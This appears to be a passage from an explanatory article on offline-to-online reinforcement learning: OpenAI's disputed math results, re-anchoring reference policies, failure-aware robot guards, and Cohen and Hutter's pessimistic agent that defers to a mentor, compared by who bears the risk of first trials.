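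A Lean check also covers only the code. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean proof and the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI's claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound is harder to judge, because the company is withholding all 1,147 pages while a committee examines them.

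If most of the results hold, a model that learned from human text can produce proofs that no person had written. It doesn't follow that reinforcement learning made them reachable. OpenAI has not named the model, released it or published its prompts. It did publish summaries of reasoning for ten families, estimates of computing power and the number of problems attempted, but not the training method. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether there was a KL penalty, or how much of the training used the model's own samples.

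They also can't tell how directly the model relied on unpublished human ideas. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating this as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The number of attempts matters because the direct test would be to give the base model the same problems and count the attempts it needs. An average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the base model needed a million such attempts for one proof, running them one after another would take over 340 years, so it could not find the proof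 in practice even though the probability was never zero.

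## Moving the bound outward

A language model can attempt a proof many times because a failure wastes only computing time, but a robot or a heart pump can't experiment so freely. When the best plan in such a task lies outside the data, the designer can still loosen the bound gradually. One way is to measure distance from the planner's latest policy instead of the original behavior. Another is to run the planner near the edge of its data and record what happens. A more cautious way is to leave the first trials to a person.

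### Using the improved policy as the new reference

A planner that maximizes E[Q(a)] − α KL(π||β) gets a policy that does at least as well as β, provided its value estimates are right. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make this policy the new reference, estimate the action values again, and repeat. (ProRL's periodic resets of its reference policy apply the same idea to language models.)

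Each round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(Q/α). If the values stay the same, the policy after t rounds is

β(a) · exp(tQ(a)/α) / Z,

which is the solution for a single round with weight α/t. The table shows what this does to the earlier three-action example, in which β takes the third action only 0.1% of the time and its estimated value is 10. The weight α is 2 in every round.

| Round | Probability of the third action | Nats from this round's reference | Nats from β | Return if it is worth 10 | Return if it is worth 0 |
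|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 2.02 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.8 | 5.4 | 8.67 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.16 | 6.9 | 9.98 | 0.00 |

After one round, the planner is still safe if the 10 is an error. Two more rounds remove this protection, even though no single round moves the policy by more than 1.8 nats.

One guarantee does survive. An action with zero probability under β keeps zero probability through any number of rounds. Hu and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions and exact calculations, the policy converges to the best one that uses only recorded actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and |A| is the number of actions, the remaining gap after t rounds is at most

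√(2 ln|A| / t) / (1−γ)².

Re-anchoring therefore turns a distribution constraint into a support constraint. It can find new routes made of recorded steps, but never a new step.

In one test, an agent has to cross a 7-by-7 grid from the bottom left to a goal at the upper right. The recorded policy goes down or left 80% of the time, and up or right 10% each. If the start and the goal are opposite corners, it would follow any of the 924 shortest routes about once in a billion trips. Re-anchoring found the best route at every penalty weight the researchers tried, while a fixed reference did worse when the weight was large. The researchers made sure the data contained every step of the route.

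With neural networks, pure re-anchoring did poorly. Hu and colleagues suspect that a limited number of training steps doesn't reach the exact solution, so the policy slips slightly outside the support and the next round starts from that mistake. They therefore keep a penalty toward the original behavior policy as well. A share λ of the total weight α goes to the latest reference and 1 − λ to β. This also stops the drift. If the values stay fixed, repeated rounds settle at

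β(a) · exp{Q(a) / [(1−λ)α]} / Z,

so the bound ends up half as strong as a single round's at λ = 0.5 and a tenth as strong at λ = 0.9. Settings of 0.5 and 0.7 usually worked best, and at 0.9 the final performance was sometimes poor.

The next table compares this combined method with TD3+BC, an earlier method that always measures distance from the recorded actions. The first five rows are averages over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

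| Data | Fixed reference (TD3+BC) | Re-anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.0 | 21.7 |
| Medium | 63.8 | 82.9 |
| Medium, replay | 62.4 | 82.7 |
| Medium and expert | 99.6 | 104.0 |
| Expert | 104.9 | 106.4 |
| AntMaze, six datasets | 27.3 | 69.3 |

The gains are small when the recorded behavior was good and much larger when it was mediocre, which is consistent with a poor reference limiting the planner.

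### Six rounds of drift

Density ratios multiply from round to round, just as they do from step to step within a plan. If each of six rounds can make any plan up to ten times as likely, the final policy can make it up to 10⁶ times as likely as it was under β, so an event that β causes once in a million times can become certain. The first round's guarantee that expected harm rises at most tenfold no longer holds.

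The designer could cap each round's ratio at 1.47, which limits the total ratio after six rounds to about 10 (1.47⁶ ≈ 10). But a single round with a cap of 10 allows every policy that these six rounds can reach, so the extra rounds help only if the planner learns better values along the way.

The alternative is to test each new reference policy before using it. If a designer runs the policy 3,000 times and never sees the harmful event, they can be 95% confident that its probability is below one in a thousand. A further round that raises this probability at most tenfold then keeps it below 1%. Repeating the test before every round maintains this limit, apart from the 5% chance of error in each test. However, the designer has to be able to recognize the event, whereas the original density-ratio guarantee also covered harms that nobody had thought of. The test also exposes someone or something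 to 3,000 runs of an untried policy.

A check against the planner's own estimates is weaker. In a second version of their method, Hu and colleagues train two policies and use the one with the higher estimated value as the reference. This made training more stable, but a value network that overestimates the value of an action will also overestimate the value of a policy that takes it. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) instead uses the past policy that performed best when run on the real task, which requires access to that task.

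### Collecting data at the edge

In *offline-to-online* reinforcement learning, a program first learns from a fixed dataset and then keeps learning by acting. Each trial adds to the data, so the support grows. Suppose a robot's records include walking speeds of up to 1 meter per second, and the planner may exceed the fastest recorded speed by up to 5%. If every batch of trials goes well, the robot can reach twice its original top speed after 15 batches.

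Moving the bound outward in steps works only if the intermediate steps are tolerable. A robot can't learn to jump over a gap by gradually jumping further, because every jump that is too short ends in the gap. The data also never covers the first trial at a new speed, so the designer has to assume that 1.05 meters per second is about as safe as 1.00.

Switching from fixed data to live trials often makes the policy worse at first. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) notes that removing the offline constraint makes performance drop, but keeping it slows learning, even though live trials can now correct overestimates. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that continuing to train with IQL lowered performance in most of its simulated movement tasks. In Hopper, performance fell sharply, recovered, and was above its starting level after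 a million steps.

A final score doesn't show whether performance dropped earlier in online training, so *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) also measures the lowest score. If a pretrained policy starts at 60, falls to 20 and then climbs to 90, it gains 30 points overall, but at its lowest it was 40 points below where it started.

They also ask whether a program should preserve the pretrained policy during the change or keep training on the old dataset. They predict that preserving whichever of the two scores higher will work better. This held in 45 of 63 combinations of dataset and pretraining method, and the opposite happened in 3. The prediction was right in 43 of the 55 cases with a clear difference in score, but in only 2 of the 8 where the scores were about equal.

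Updating the reference policy on the new data can hurt performance. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) studied agents that no longer have the original dataset. If the reference keeps training to imitate the agent's recent behavior, it soon copies the agent's narrow range of actions and loses the variety it learned from the original data. The value network is then trained on fewer kinds of actions. Freezing the pretrained reference worked substantially better for three algorithms across seven groups of tasks.

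How cautious the offline policy should be depends on whether the task will change. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares optimistic policies, trained for a high predicted return, with pessimistic ones, trained to avoid states and actions where the world model is uncertain. Each policy was then trained online for 100,000 steps, either on the original task or on a version with stronger gravity, more friction and altered rewards. The table shows average scores over four datasets.

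| Task during practice | Optimistic policy | Pessimistic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the data | 57.2 | 86.2 |
| Changed | 68.2 | 33.8 |

The paper's own method, HiP3, keeps a pool of policies with different degrees of caution and learns which one to use in each state. Its score still fell at first, by an average of 7.9 points on four unchanged tasks and 12.7 on their changed versions. Half of the 24 runs took about 12,000 steps or more to return to their starting score, and the slowest took 38,000. The researchers suggest keeping the offline policy as a fallback during this period.

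HiP3 also runs some trials that are not counted in its 100,000-step budget. Before practice begins, it runs each policy in the pool on the new task for up to 500 steps and keeps the best five. With 100 policies, this can take 50,000 steps. These steps are harmless in a simulator, but on a real machine each run would try an untested policy. Ranking the policies from recorded data, without these runs, lowered the average score on four changed tasks only from 82.1 to 78.4.

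### Counting the failures

A drop in average score doesn't show how many things broke. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, count failures that need human help, such as a robot arm pushing an object out of reach or knocking over a vase. (Huanyu Li, Lu Li of the three-regimes study and the Li who studied wrong rewards are three different people.)

One robot system has a second policy, called the recovery policy, for getting out of risky situations. Before each action, a world model simulates the next few steps and estimates the risk of failure. If the risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. In simulation, this reduced the number of failed episodes by an average of 43.6%. On a real robot arm, over 50 training episodes per task, it reduced recorded failures by 73.1%.

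Over a million simulated steps, the guarded robot still failed in about 880 to 3,390 episodes, depending on the task. The highest figure comes from a task in which the robot pushes a fragile object around a wall, where each failure would mean a broken object on real equipment.

The guard also has to learn to recognize failure. For the simulated tasks, the researchers added noise to the pretrained policy and recorded 20,000 to 200,000 steps of sequences that contained failures. For the real robot, they steered the arm into failures by remote control. Causing failures on purpose is reasonable with a ball on artificial turf, but nobody can collect such data from heart patients. The guard may also miss kinds of failure unlike those in its training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that offline-to-online learning is "not a loophole around safety", because a policy that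 collects data is already controlling a real system.

### Leaving first trials to a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an idealized agent that avoids causing new kinds of events itself. It can hand any decision to a *mentor*, which may be a person or a policy known to be safe.

The agent weights many models of the world by how well they fit its experience. Starting with the highest-weighted model, it keeps adding models until their total weight exceeds a level b (β in the paper), which sets how pessimistic the agent is. It then looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst of these models.

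Suppose it has four models and two available plans, with values between 0 and 1.

| World model | Weight | Familiar plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 2% | 0.4 | 0 |

At b = 0.85, the agent keeps A and B and chooses the new plan, which is worth at least 0.8 under both. At b = 0.95, it also keeps C and chooses the familiar plan, which has a worst-case value of 0.5, compared with 0 for the new plan. An agent that maximized average value would choose the new plan, which averages 0.78, compared with 0.59 for the familiar plan.

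To decide whether to call the mentor, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their weights, then calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. The mentor takes over if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

### What the pessimistic agent guarantees

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a robot starting a fire. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent never causes E for the first time, with probability at least

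1 − (1−b) / (c·w),

where w is the initial weight of the true world model and c depends on E. The true model must be among those the agent considers, and a program must be able to recognize E within certain limits on time and memory. The designer doesn't have to describe E, or even think of it.

The proof uses a copy of the true model that makes the same predictions until E happens, after which it predicts zero reward forever. No experience before E can tell the two apart, so the copy always has c times the weight of the true model. If b is high enough, the agent keeps the copy, and any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or calls the mentor. (Cohen and colleagues later used the same kind of copy in their argument against ordinary Bayesian imitators.)

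The pessimism may have to be extreme. If w and c are both one in a thousand, 99% confidence requires b = 0.99999999. The same setting protects against all events with an equal or higher c at once. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while at the start can make w much larger in practice.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent won't start a fire, but it also won't be the first to try a treatment that works. The mentor has to try it first, and one demonstration may not be enough. The second use of the treatment is also an event that has never happened, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves that to the mentor too.

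The agent can still do better than its mentor with familiar actions. In the paper's example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. At any level of pessimism, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An observer will then become 99% certain that the coin is biased, which would probably never happen with the mentor alone. If b is close to 1, the theorem implies that the flip that convinces the observer is most likely the mentor's. So the agent's ordinary actions can lead up to an unprecedented event that the mentor completes without noticing.

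Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of calling the mentor falls to zero. They give no time limit for either. As the agent calls the mentor less often, it has fewer chances to see something new. If it calls the mentor 1,000 times in total, and the mentor tries a certain good idea once in 10,000 decisions, the agent has about a 10% chance of seeing that idea.

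Like the later pessimistic imitator, this agent would take far too much computation to run in a complex world. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would still outperform people at many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own experience makes 99% certain.

### When a first trial can't be undone

The three approaches expose different people to the first trial of a new plan.

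| | Re-anchoring | Collecting new data | Deferring to a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Users of the finished policy, unless the designer tests each round | People and equipment near the agent while it learns | The mentor and anyone the mentor's action affects |
| How soon a new plan is available | After more computation | After enough successful trials nearby | After the mentor has shown it, perhaps several times |
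| What limits the harm | Only the original support, and only if the calculations are exact | Small steps, monitoring and a fallback policy | The mentor's judgment |

Re-anchoring is the fastest way to move the bound outward. Hu and colleagues' basic program takes 8.5 seconds per 1,000 training steps, so a million steps take less than two and a half hours. But this training doesn't show whether a new plan works. If the policy goes straight into use, its users may face many untested changes at once.

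Collecting data spreads the risk over many smaller trials. This clearly helps when a mistake wastes a little time or breaks a cheap part, because each failure improves the next estimate. It helps much less when a single failure can be final, because a fallback policy can't help afterward. If each of 100 first trials has an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

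A mentor who takes over the decision may know things missing from the data. A doctor may know from physiology that a certain pump setting would be fatal, or may want to test it on an animal first. But if the mentor knows no more than the agent, the first trial is just as dangerous. Cohen and Hutter note that no learning method can guarantee a limited loss in every environment, because some environments contain traps from which an agent can never recover. If one of two unmarked doors leads to a trap and the other to a reward, an agent that never opens either is safe but never reaches the reward.
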